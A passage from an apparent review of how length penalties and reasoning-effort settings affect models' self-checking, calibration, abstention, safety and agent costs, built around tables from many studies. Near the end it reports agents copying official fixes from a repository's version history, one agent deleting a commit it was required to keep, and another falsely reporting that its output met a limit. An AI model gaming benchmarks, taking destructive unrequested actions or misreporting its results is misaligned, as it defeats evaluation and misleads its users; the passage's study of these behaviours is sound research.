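| Marker words and length | +5.8 points | −53.1% |
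| Marker words only | +5.6 points | −29.6% |
| Length only | +1.4 points | −58.1% |

This suggests that penalizing marker words does less harm than penalizing length. However, the length-only run used a weight of 0.05, a quarter of ARLCP's total, and still shortened responses the most, which is hard to explain. The changes are also measured against the model before training, so they include any changes that ordinary reinforcement learning would have made.

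Part of the evidence for the marker-word penalty is that wrong responses to AIME problems contained more marker words than right ones, but this difference may only reflect the difficulty of the problems.

Chen, Zhou and Hu make a much smaller adjustment. They lower an existing token penalty by up to 10% on passages that form the argument and raise it by 10% on passages with exactly repeated sentences. Responses were 3.1% shorter than with the unadjusted penalty, and sample accuracy stayed at 62.07%. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 86.1% to 87.7%. Raising the penalty on repeated sentences without lowering it on the argument changed almost nothing.

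### What happens to checks under ordinary length penalties

Penalties on total length also reduce checking. Li and colleagues labelled reasoning traces on 100 olympiad-level problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three released models trained for shorter reasoning. One of the three, ThinkPrune, was trained under a token limit that was lowered in stages.

| Model | Tokens per response | Verification tokens | Verification share |
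|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9,897 | 1,131 | 11.4% |
| Arora and Zanette | 5,312 | 528 | 9.9% |
| ThinkPrune | 4,054 | 339 | 8.4% |
| L1 | 2,437 | 170 | 7.0% |

Verification shrank by a larger proportion than the rest of the trace in all three models. L1 lost 85% of its verification tokens and 75% of its tokens overall, and its traces alternated much less between analysis and verification. Some of the difference may not come from the length reward, because L1 started from a model that had already been trained further. The labels don't show how many of the missing checks would have caught an error.

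Liu and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion with LASER-D, an extension of their step reward. LASER-D sets separate target lengths for easy, medium and hard problems and updates them during training. Each target is the shortest length at which a group of rollouts should still contain at least one complete, correct response. The method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 28.9% to 34.2% and cut its token use by 64%. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper also reports fewer redundant "self-reflections".

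The evidence about reflection comes from other runs, with a lower target length and smaller AIME gains. Marker words became less frequent per token as responses shortened, then more frequent again later in training. In a variant called LASER-DE, backtracking fell from over 30% of labelled behaviors to just above 10%, while verification's share stayed about the same. But this variant's responses ended up about a third as long as the original model's, so a stable share could still mean far fewer checks. Liu and colleagues call the lost backtracking unnecessary, but they did not test whether any of it had been correcting errors.

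*REA-RL* is closer to a controlled test. Deng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, with and without a length reward like Kimi's. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers and added a penalty for responses with unusually few marker words. In this table, more tokens per marker word means less frequent reflection.

| Training | GSM8K | Tokens per marker word | AIME 2024 | Tokens per marker word |
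|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 91.7%, 1,344 tokens | 105 | 48.3%, 10,460 tokens | 85 |
| No length reward | 92.9%, 1,570 tokens | 98 | 50.4%, 10,170 tokens | 82 |
| Length reward | 86.0%, 420 tokens | 814 | 50.0%, 8,050 tokens | 99 |
| Revised length reward and marker-word penalty | 92.7%, 880 tokens | 142 | 54.6%, 9,020 tokens | 86 |

With the length reward, marker words on GSM8K fell from roughly 13 to about 0.5 per response, and accuracy was seven points lower than without it. On the AIME, both changed little. Deng and colleagues explain that the model needs reflection to earn the accuracy reward on hard problems. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably contributes, since it applies the length reward at full strength when every answer in a group is correct.

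The recovery in accuracy in the last row may come from longer responses rather than restored checks, because those responses were also twice as long on GSM8K, which left more room for the working. The new penalty counts words, so a model could satisfy it by writing "but" more often without checking its work more.

### Whether useful checks disappear

None of these experiments counts the errors a model catches before and after training with a length penalty, so the loss of useful checking is inferred from fewer checks and, in some runs, lower accuracy. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) similarly infers a shift from removing redundant reasoning toward underthinking from changes during training. Shorter responses were more often right at first, but this relationship weakened as the penalty continued. A stronger penalty also reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length.

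A direct test would compare how often models trained with and without the penalty recover from mistakes, using problems where the first answer is usually wrong or traces that already contain a mistake. *Know When to Stop* (2026) used a similar measure on AIME problems when it calculated the share of traces with a wrong intermediate answer that still ended correctly. Models trained with its method, DASH, often had both a high recovery rate and high accuracy. But DASH assigns credit to separate segments of a trace according to the model's intermediate answers, so its results don't show the effect of a plain token penalty.

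Models can produce shorter traces and also check their work better. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models to judge whether solutions were correct. After this training, they needed significantly fewer tokens to solve problems. On a set built to test self-checking, they also detected and corrected errors more often than models trained only to produce solutions.

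## Calibration, abstention and other kinds of reliability

A model that stops reasoning early is usually right less often, but it can still be perfectly calibrated if it lowers its stated confidence to match. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time after 5,000 tokens and 70% of the time after 1,000. If it states 90% confidence after the long trace and 70% after the short one, its calibration error is zero in both cases. If a length penalty trains it to stop at 1,000 tokens and it keeps stating 90%, its calibration error is 0.20.

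A reward of correctness minus a length penalty does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so training changes when the model stops but gives it no incentive to lower that confidence.

Even with perfect calibration, a shorter trace can make confidence less useful. In the example, the calibrated model's Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.21 when the model stops early, because it has less evidence about whether its answer is right. A worse Brier score after shortening therefore does not by itself indicate overconfidence.

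### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the missing incentive. In their method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), the model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. Its reward is

R = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one earns −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.04 at 20%. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward simplifies to

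average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p. At that point the average reward is p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties and show that other bounded scoring rules can also work. The logarithmic score can't replace the Brier term because it has no lower limit. With that score, a model with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 if it stated its true confidence, but it could earn zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence.

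Subtracting a length penalty would leave the incentive for accurate confidence intact:

average reward = p² − (q − p)² − γ × length

The length penalty doesn't depend on the stated confidence q, so wherever the model stops, it does best to state its actual probability of being correct, p. With γ at 0.05 per thousand tokens and p at 0.7, a model that stops after 1,000 tokens receives an average reward of 0.44 if it states 70% and 0.40 if it states 90%. The one complication is that working out a confidence estimate also takes tokens, which are penalized.

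Unlike a correctness reward, the Brier term would also reward checks that confirm an answer. In the earlier example, the answer has an 80% chance of being right, and the check agrees with 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The model can raise its confidence to 93% if the check agrees and lower it to 22% if it doesn't. This reduces the average Brier penalty from 0.16 to 0.087, even if the model never changes its answer. With a length penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens, that reduction would offset the penalty for a check of nearly 1,500 tokens.

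The combined reward adds little for improvement on hard problems. Because the average reward grows with p², raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 0.0925. A plain correctness reward would add 0.05 in both cases. A given length penalty would therefore make the model stop reasoning sooner on problems it seldom solves. This is a prediction from the formula, which Damani and colleagues' experiments don't test because their reward has no length term.

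They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The table compares the model before training, after training on correctness alone and after RLCR.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
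|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The model trained on correctness alone had a Brier score of 0.37 on HotpotQA, equal to its error rate, as it would be if the model always stated 100% confidence. Its calibration still improved on HotpotQA because its accuracy rose, but on the other tests its accuracy barely changed and its calibration got worse.

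Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA, close to RLCR's, and 0.24 on the other tests. This suggests a way to get usable confidence estimates from a model that isn't rewarded for calibration, although running a second large model would use some of the computation that a length penalty saves.

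### Reasoning on and off

If reasoning improves calibration as well as accuracy, shortening it could harm both. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Across six sets of questions, the reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart (57% compared with 64%) but had a lower calibration error (0.209 compared with 0.246).

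Most of these pairs differ in training as well as in how much they reason. Only Qwen3-32B was tested in two modes with the same weights. On TriviaQA, its calibration error was 0.207 with reasoning off and 0.063 with it on. But the paper's tables give exactly the same results for QwQ, a different model, on all six datasets, so one model's results are probably a copying error.

Yoon and colleagues ran two other experiments that relate more directly to length. In the first, they stopped traces after each tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration improved fairly steadily as the trace went on, but the ordinary models' calibration did not improve consistently. In the second, they had GPT-4.1 edit the traces of one reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and asked that model to answer from the edited version.

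| Trace | TriviaQA accuracy | Calibration error | NonambigQA accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 49.1% | 0.195 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 50.0% | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 50.0% | 0.341 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 45.7% | 0.359 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking did not lower accuracy, but it nearly quadrupled the calibration error on TriviaQA. A length penalty is most likely to remove these parts, because they use tokens without affecting the correctness reward on these questions.

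However, the edited traces are not quite what a penalized model would write. They contain only the argument for the final answer, with no sign that the model had considered any other. A model that learned to write short traces under a reward like RLCR's could also learn how confident to be after a short trace. A reward for correctness and length alone would give it no incentive to learn this.

When Yoon and colleagues forced models to keep reasoning for longer by adding "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve. They suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters more than its length.

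People often run a model several times and treat agreement among its answers as another sign of reliability. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight answers per problem with reasoning on and eight with it off from each of two Qwen3 models. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten combinations of model and test. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. The result held when Althoubi compared only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice.

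When wrong answers match, agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. But with reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right also fell from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, majority voting corrected about a quarter of the remaining errors with reasoning on or off. Turning reasoning off would therefore make wrong answers more varied but also much more common.

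Other signs of confidence can change meaning when the amount of reasoning changes. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability on the answer's tokens correlated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with incorrect answers when it was on. A developer relying on such a signal would need to retest it after shortening a model's traces.

### More effort in the same model

Effort settings allow a closer comparison, because the weights stay the same. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high effort. Average calibration across the five tests improved with more effort, although the paper's abstract concludes that reasoning models become more overconfident as they reason more. On the science test GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration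 error by 5.5%. The exception was SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where accuracy rose slightly and calibration error rose much more.

Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. The calibration error on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude from low to high effort, which means the models became more confident in wrong answers.

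A perfectly calibrated model could produce that result, so it is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems. Suppose a model can't tell which questions it will get wrong. At low effort it answers 60% of questions correctly and states 60% confidence every time, and at high effort it answers 80% correctly and states 80% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated at both settings, but its confidence on the questions it misses both times rises by 20 percentage points. The SimpleQA result is better evidence of overconfidence because it includes the questions that the model got right.

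*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) reports calibration errors that must be wrong, so they are not reliable further evidence of harm. Hiremath and Hiremath gave Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model, 47 trick questions and prompted it to reason at four levels of detail. They report calibration errors of 0.044 with no reasoning, 0.104 with light reasoning, 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy. But they also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.49 with no reasoning and by 0.245 with heavy reasoning, and the calibration error can't be smaller than that gap.

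Between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, while average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%. Overconfidence therefore fell by about half, contrary to the paper's title. This evidence is weak, because only 42% of all responses in the study were usable, and an unsure model may be more likely to leave out the number the study needed.

Two other studies asked models for ranges instead of confidence percentages. A well-calibrated model's 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked nine reasoning models and two ordinary ones to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The 95% intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time. Higher reasoning effort widened the intervals but, pooled across the reasoning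 models, did not significantly change how often they contained the true value. The choice of model mattered more. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, and those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%.

Comparing effort levels in this study is difficult because the models did not answer the same questions at each level. DeepSeek-Reasoner answered every question at high effort but gave no usable answer to 88.8% of them at low effort, mostly because it ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. Its median error was lower at low effort (5.9%) than at high effort (24.2%), probably because the few questions it answered at low effort were easy.

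Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, found more benefit from reasoning effort. They asked models for 90% intervals on future quantities, such as the 2025 shortfall in world silver supply. The table shows how often the intervals contained the true value.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
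| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

Three of the four models improved, and they also did better on a score that penalizes needlessly wide intervals. The benchmark has 1,000 questions, so chance could account for differences of two or three points. Only Claude Opus 4.5's gain of seven points is clearly larger than that.

### Why the studies disagree

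Part of the disagreement comes from how calibration error works. If a model states about 90% confidence whatever the question, its calibration error is roughly 90% minus its accuracy. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% then cuts the error from 0.30 to 0.20, even though the model is no better at recognizing its mistakes. Mei and colleagues' four models were close to this pattern. Across the five tests, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error ranged from −0.69 for Claude to −1 for Gemini.

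The effect of effort on calibration therefore depends on whether reasoning helps with the task. A model can work out the answers to many GPQA questions, so extra reasoning raised accuracy and brought accuracy closer to the stated confidence. On SimpleQA, a model can't derive a fact it never learned, but it can write a longer argument for its guess and then state more confidence.

The same distinction may explain why Hobor and colleagues' results differ from Qin and Andriushchenko's. Claude Opus 4.5 appears in both studies. On population statistics, its median error was about 23% at every effort level, so extra reasoning evidently gave it little new information. When forecasting, it could consider reasons why a quantity might turn out higher or lower than expected, which may have improved its ranges.

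The same method can also affect models differently, so results from one company's model don't reliably predict results from another's. Mei and colleagues gave each reasoning trace to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to find flaws and estimate the chance that the answer was right. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

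If a length penalty lowered an overconfident model's accuracy by ten points but left its confidence unchanged, its calibration error would rise by about 0.10. Where longer reasoning only builds false confidence, a penalty might improve calibration. Studies that vary reasoning effort can't confirm either prediction, because lowering the effort changes only the model's instructions, while a length penalty changes its weights.

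Statistical correction can repair calibration without extra reasoning. Hobor and colleagues used conformal prediction, setting aside 30% of the answers to measure how far the true values were from the estimates, in units of the interval's width. If 95% of the true values are within three widths of the estimate, the corrected interval extends three widths on either side of each new estimate. The correction brought most models close to the 95% target at each effort level. It works only if new questions resemble those used for the correction, and the corrected intervals can be too wide to be useful.

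### Guessing instead of abstaining

A model that is unsure can also decline to answer. A 1-or-0 correctness reward discourages this, because "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer and a guess might be right. Adding a per-token penalty to every answer doesn't remove the incentive to guess. A short "I don't know" then scores better than a long failed attempt, but a guess of the same length scores at least as well as "I don't know" on average.

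Abstaining can improve a model's score only if a wrong answer scores lower than no answer. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, a model with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average by answering, so it should answer only when p exceeds 50%. A model that has stopped reasoning too early for p to reach 50% would do best to reason further or abstain.

Training for reasoning can sharply reduce abstention even without a length penalty. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models of the same size on two tests of factual knowledge. An ordinary 32-billion-parameter model declined to answer 2,492 questions. A version trained on another model's reasoning traces declined 76, and one with further reinforcement learning declined 63. On the harder test, SimpleQA, accuracy was 5.3%, 7.3% and 6.8% respectively, so nearly all the extra answers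 must have been wrong. The same reasoning training greatly improved calibration on mathematics, so a model can become better calibrated on one kind of task while abstaining far less on another.

*Thinking Out Loud* also reports that models tend to state higher confidence after shorter reasoning. This is a correlation across questions, and easy questions probably produce both short traces and high confidence. It doesn't show that shortening traces with a penalty would raise confidence.

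Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from an independent testing company, scores abstention in the way just described. It has 6,000 factual questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It also reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which is really a rate of guessing:

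guess rate = wrong answers / all responses that are not correct

Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and 20% incorrectly, and declines the rest. Its guess rate is 50% and its net score is 40. A second model that answers 50% correctly and 5% incorrectly, and also declines the rest, has a guess rate of 10% and a higher net score of 45, although it gives fewer correct answers.

Current models differ in how often they give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68% at maximum effort, but a net score of only 46. These figures imply that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, a guess rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a guess rate of 11%, which implies an accuracy of about 59%.

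The headline results show little difference between the top effort settings. In the September version, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at "high" and 43 at the next setting up, "xhigh". In v1.1, Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy was 67% at "xhigh" and 68% at "max". Neither comparison shows whether the models guessed more at higher effort. If a model answered another 10% of the questions at higher effort, half of them correctly, its net score would stay the same while its guess rate rose. The comparisons also leave out low effort, where a change in guessing would matter most to a user trying to save tokens.

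### Models trained to write shorter traces

In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested released models that other teams had trained to reason more briefly, including both versions of L1, whose reward includes a target length. They compared each model with an uncompressed baseline, using the same prompts and always taking the most probable next token.

They measured abstention with questions from FaithEval that can't be answered from the passage provided, counting how often the model identified them as unanswerable. For safety, they used 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and measured the share of responses that another model, Llama Guard 3, classified as safe. In the table, DPO is their own method, and the token counts are for the unanswerable questions.

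| Base model and training | Recognized as unanswerable | Tokens | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, baseline | 51.0% | 1,125 | 21.5% |
| L1-Exact | 34.6% | 395 | 20.3% |
| L1-Max | 36.6% | 409 | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, baseline | 60.2% | 373 | 30.5% |
| L1-Exact | 56.4% | 362 | 29.0% |
| L1-Max | 58.4% | 343 | 28.8% |
| DPO | 63.4% | 231 | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, baseline | 75.8% | 523 | 68.8% |
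| L1-Exact | 79.0% | 373 | 58.8% |
| L1-Max | 76.2% | 326 | 58.0% |
| DPO | 75.0% | 452 | 65.0% |

On the smallest model, L1 training cut recognition of unanswerable questions by about 15 points and barely changed safety. On Qwen3-8B, recognition improved slightly, but the share of safe responses fell by about ten points. When acting as agents with tools, the L1 versions of Qwen3-8B also completed about 61 to 62% of harmful tasks, compared with 55.5% without L1 training. Their accuracy on a test in 29 languages rose by one to two points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the loss of safety.

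Shorter traces can't account for all of these losses. Thinkless, a method that trains a model to choose between brief and extended reasoning, lowered recognition of unanswerable questions from 53.2% to 36.4% in another 1.5-billion-parameter model, even though the model's responses to those questions grew from 487 to 691 tokens. A system prompt that asked Qwen3-8B to be concise made its responses to harmful requests longer, and fewer of them were safe.

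Zeng and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Further training may overwrite the weights that support refusals, or a short trace may leave less room to consider whether a request is harmful. The Thinkless result fits the overwriting explanation better. L1's results on the smallest model fit either explanation, since that model's traces on unanswerable questions became about 65% shorter.

The length term may not be responsible for L1's losses. L1 trains only on mathematics problems that have answers, so it never rewards a model for pointing out that a question can't be answered. *Thinking Out Loud* found a steep fall in abstention after reasoning training with no reported length penalty. The length term is a more likely cause in the smallest model, because its baseline, DeepScaleR-1.5B, still recognized 51.0% of the unanswerable questions after reinforcement learning on the same set of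 mathematics problems without a length term. Zeng and colleagues did not include a control that received the same further training as L1 without the length term, which would be needed to separate the causes. They also didn't ask the models to state their confidence, so their results don't show whether L1 changed calibration.

Another weakness of the FaithEval measure is that it includes only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would score 100%. Qwen3-8B's gain of 3.2 points under L1-Exact could reflect better judgment or just more frequent refusals. *AA-Omniscience* avoids this problem because declining a question earns no points.

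To compare methods, Zeng and colleagues also combine reliability and length in one score:

E = (score / baseline score)² × √(baseline length / length)

A value above 1 counts as a net benefit. L1-Exact's result on the smallest model is (34.6/51.0)² × √(1,125/395), or 0.78. The squared term alone is 0.46, so the shorter traces offset more than half of the penalty for a one-third drop in recognition. The original percentages are more useful to someone who needs the model to recognize unanswerable questions.

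### Brevity without the same loss of safety

Zeng and colleagues' own method shows that shortening need not reduce safety as much as L1 did. It uses direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. They took the pairs from two public collections of human and AI judgments and kept only those in which the response judged better was also the shorter one.

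On Qwen3-8B, DPO reduced the share of safe responses by 3.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance on a test of 400 requests. Recognition of unanswerable questions fell by less than a point. On grade-school and competition mathematics, traces became 19.3% shorter and accuracy stayed about the same. But the paper reports only 63.0% accuracy for the original model on MATH-500, whereas Kang and colleagues measured 97.4% for Qwen3-8B. The test setup probably cut off or misgraded many answers, which weakens the evidence that shortening the traces preserved accuracy.

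The method also made traces longer on the hardest mathematics, by 4.5% on the 2024 AIME and 6.7% on the 2025 AIME. Accuracy fell by 3.3 points on each, or one problem out of 30. DPO shortened Qwen3-8B's responses to harmful requests by only 5%, compared with 19 to 26% for L1, so part of DPO's advantage in safety may come from changing the model less.

Its results on another model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, are more encouraging. DPO cut the average response to a harmful request from 1,378 tokens to 376, while the share of safe responses rose from 71.5% to 82.2%. Recognition of unanswerable questions rose from 68.4% to 75.2%, although responses to those questions became longer. Zeng and colleagues did not test whether the choice of response pairs or the DPO method itself produced these gains.

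## Agents and unseen computation: costs that a token penalty misses

A length penalty counts the tokens a model writes. When the model works as an agent over many steps, much of the cost comes from tokens it reads. Each call resends the history of the run, so steps cost more as the run gets longer.

Suppose an agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions. At each step it writes 500 tokens and gets 800 tokens back from its tools, and all of this stays in the history. Over n steps it reads

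tokens read = 2,000 × n + 1,300 × n(n − 1)/2

which is 78,500 tokens in a run of 10 steps. Now suppose that a length penalty cuts its writing to 200 tokens per step, but the agent misjudges the problem at the start, edits the wrong file and needs 20 steps. It writes 4,000 tokens instead of 5,000, so a penalty on written tokens falls by 20%. But it reads 230,000 tokens, almost three times as many as before. Providers usually charge less for text they have just processed, but they still charge for it, and the user also has to wait for the extra steps.

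### A length penalty in agent training

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, used a penalty on written tokens to train a 4-billion-parameter coding agent at Microsoft Research. A run that finished and solved its task earned

R = 1 − α × ln(n / N) if n is above N, and R = 1 otherwise

where n counts everything the agent wrote, including its commands, and N is a free allowance. Tool output carried no penalty, and failed runs earned zero whatever their length. Because of the logarithm, going from N to 2N tokens costs as much as going from 2N to 4N, so each extra token costs less as the run gets longer.

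The agent was trained in five rounds, and the penalty was added in the third because the agent's reasoning had been getting longer. The table shows results on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified.

| After round | Tasks solved | Tokens written | Steps | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.4% | 16,300 | 30.2 | 540 |
| 3 (penalty added) | 58.3% | 13,200 | 33.7 | 392 |
| 4 | 58.6% | 14,700 | 43.4 | 339 |
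| 5 | 61.6% | 19,300 | 62.9 | 307 |

The agent wrote less at each step but took more steps, as would be expected if the penalty moved computation into longer runs. This evidence is only suggestive, because each round used new training tasks and the fifth also doubled the number of steps allowed. Within the third round, tool calls on the training tasks actually fell, from 52.2 to 38.6 per run.

Over the rounds, the agent also mostly stopped sending several tool calls in one step. When Kim and colleagues trained a version on runs with bundled calls, it needed about a third fewer steps but solved about two percentage points fewer tasks. An agent rereads its history at each step, so bundling calls reduces rereading, but a penalty on written tokens gives the agent little reason to do it.

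Under this penalty, the share of runs with at least one verification action rose from 53.4% before training to 94.3% after the fifth round, whereas in mathematics checking often disappeared. A model solving a mathematics problem has to write out its check, but an agent can run a test with a short command and read the result without penalty. Successful runs were 8.1 percentage points more likely than failed runs on the same task to include a test after the last edit. This is a correlation, but a test that runs the code is stronger evidence than a model rereading its own argument.

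### What more effort buys an agent

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (October 2026) studies effort settings rather than training penalties, and measures the whole cost of a run, including input. It tests three versions of GPT-5.6 (sol, terra and luna), Claude Sonnet 5, and four open-weight models: GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For each model and test, it varies the effort and keeps the tasks, prompts and scaffold the same.

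Two of the tests, the 2026 AIME and GPQA Diamond, need only one response per question. The other two use agents. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of changes to real software projects, and the researchers used 44 of its tasks. They did not run the GPT-5.6 models or Claude Sonnet 5 at "max" because it was too expensive, so the highest setting for those four was "xhigh".

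Models usually solved more tasks in total at higher effort settings. GPT-5.6-luna went from 49.4% on Terminal-Bench at "low" to 70.8% at "xhigh". But GPT-5.6-sol went from 76 of 89 tasks at "high" to 73 at "xhigh", solving five new tasks but failing eight it had solved at "high". All eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest. DeepSeek's own agent tests showed similar drops.

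The researchers ran each agent task only once per setting, and an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next without any change in effort. GPT-5.6-sol's result changed on 13 tasks, eight in one direction and five in the other. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time.

The study also analyzed published results from DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks and four runs of each at every setting. A task counted as lost only if at least one lower-effort run had solved it and all four higher-effort runs failed. Even so, Claude Sonnet 5 lost 12 tasks and gained 7 between "high" and "xhigh". Overall, reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance, so the study doesn't show that more effort makes any particular task harder, but it does show that someone who pays for one run at high effort can't count on solving everything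 that low effort would have solved.

### The cost of effort on tasks that don't need it

The results on cost are firmer. The researchers compared costs across settings, using only the tasks that a model solved at every setting. On Terminal-Bench, going from "low" to "xhigh" multiplied the average cost by 2.51 for GPT-5.6-sol and 3.04 for Claude Sonnet 5. The largest increase for any model and test was 42-fold.

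GPT-5.6-sol's average cost per task on SWE-Bench Pro rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Input charges made up $0.43 of that increase, or 44%, because the average run went from 14.7 calls to 28.4. On DeepSWE, input accounted for 69 to 91% of the cost at every setting, and reasoning for at most 15% where the records list it separately. A length penalty that halved the reasoning without changing the number of steps would therefore reduce the cost by well under a tenth.

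Switching reasoning off can even raise the total cost. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 5.4 calls at "low" and 21.5 with reasoning off, and the total cost was 4.58 times as high with reasoning off. The input charge rose about twelvefold, from $0.0021 to $0.0258, because there were four times as many calls and the average call included a much longer history.

Selecting tasks after the fact makes high effort look more wasteful than it would to someone who has to choose an effort level before knowing which tasks are easy. It also leaves out the tasks that only higher effort solves. But the comparison still shows that these models don't cut their spending to the low-effort level when a task turns out to be easy.

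The researchers also estimated the cost of the user's time:

full cost = provider's bill + hourly wage × hours spent generating output

Valuing the user's waiting time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour raised GPT-5.6-sol's cost at "xhigh" on the same SWE-Bench Pro tasks from $1.24 to $4.62, which corresponds to about six minutes of waiting. The estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting, so it is probably too high for people who leave an agent running in the background. However, it leaves out the time tools take to run.

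### More checking and more copying

More effort also changed what the agents did. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the steps of runs on 30 tasks from each agent test, and the researchers counted the steps labelled as planning a check, running one, or comparing its result with the agent's prediction. The table gives the average counts for Claude Sonnet 5's own runs on Terminal-Bench.

| Outcome at both settings | Verification steps at lowest effort | At highest effort |
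|---|---|---|
| Passed | 6.6 | 12.3 |
| Failed | 4.3 | 5.5 |

On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked more at their highest effort setting, whether they passed a task at both settings or failed it at both. The researchers rightly conclude that extra checking need not change the result. But these counts leave out every task on which the result changed, so they can't be used to tell how often checking helps.

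An agent can check its work and still miss an error that makes it fail, as happened in two Terminal-Bench tasks. In one, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the output failed the task's test of that limit. In the other, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository. At "max" effort it did more checking than at lower effort, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit that the task required it to keep. Each model passed its task at lower effort.

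Higher effort also led agents to look for existing answers. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment sometimes contains the official fix in the project's version history. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at "low" and 75.0% at "xhigh". In one run at "xhigh", it wrote its own solution, found the official one, copied it over its own file and confirmed that the two matched exactly. That run cost 5.3 times as much as a run with reasoning off that solved the same task without the official fix.

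The researchers then removed the version history, restricted internet access and reran the same 44 tasks. This table compares the highest setting tested for each model with the lowest setting that keeps reasoning on ("high" for GLM-5.2, "low" for the others).

| Model | Original, lowest | Original, highest | Corrected, lowest | Corrected, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.4% | 77.3% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
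| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.8% | 72.7% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
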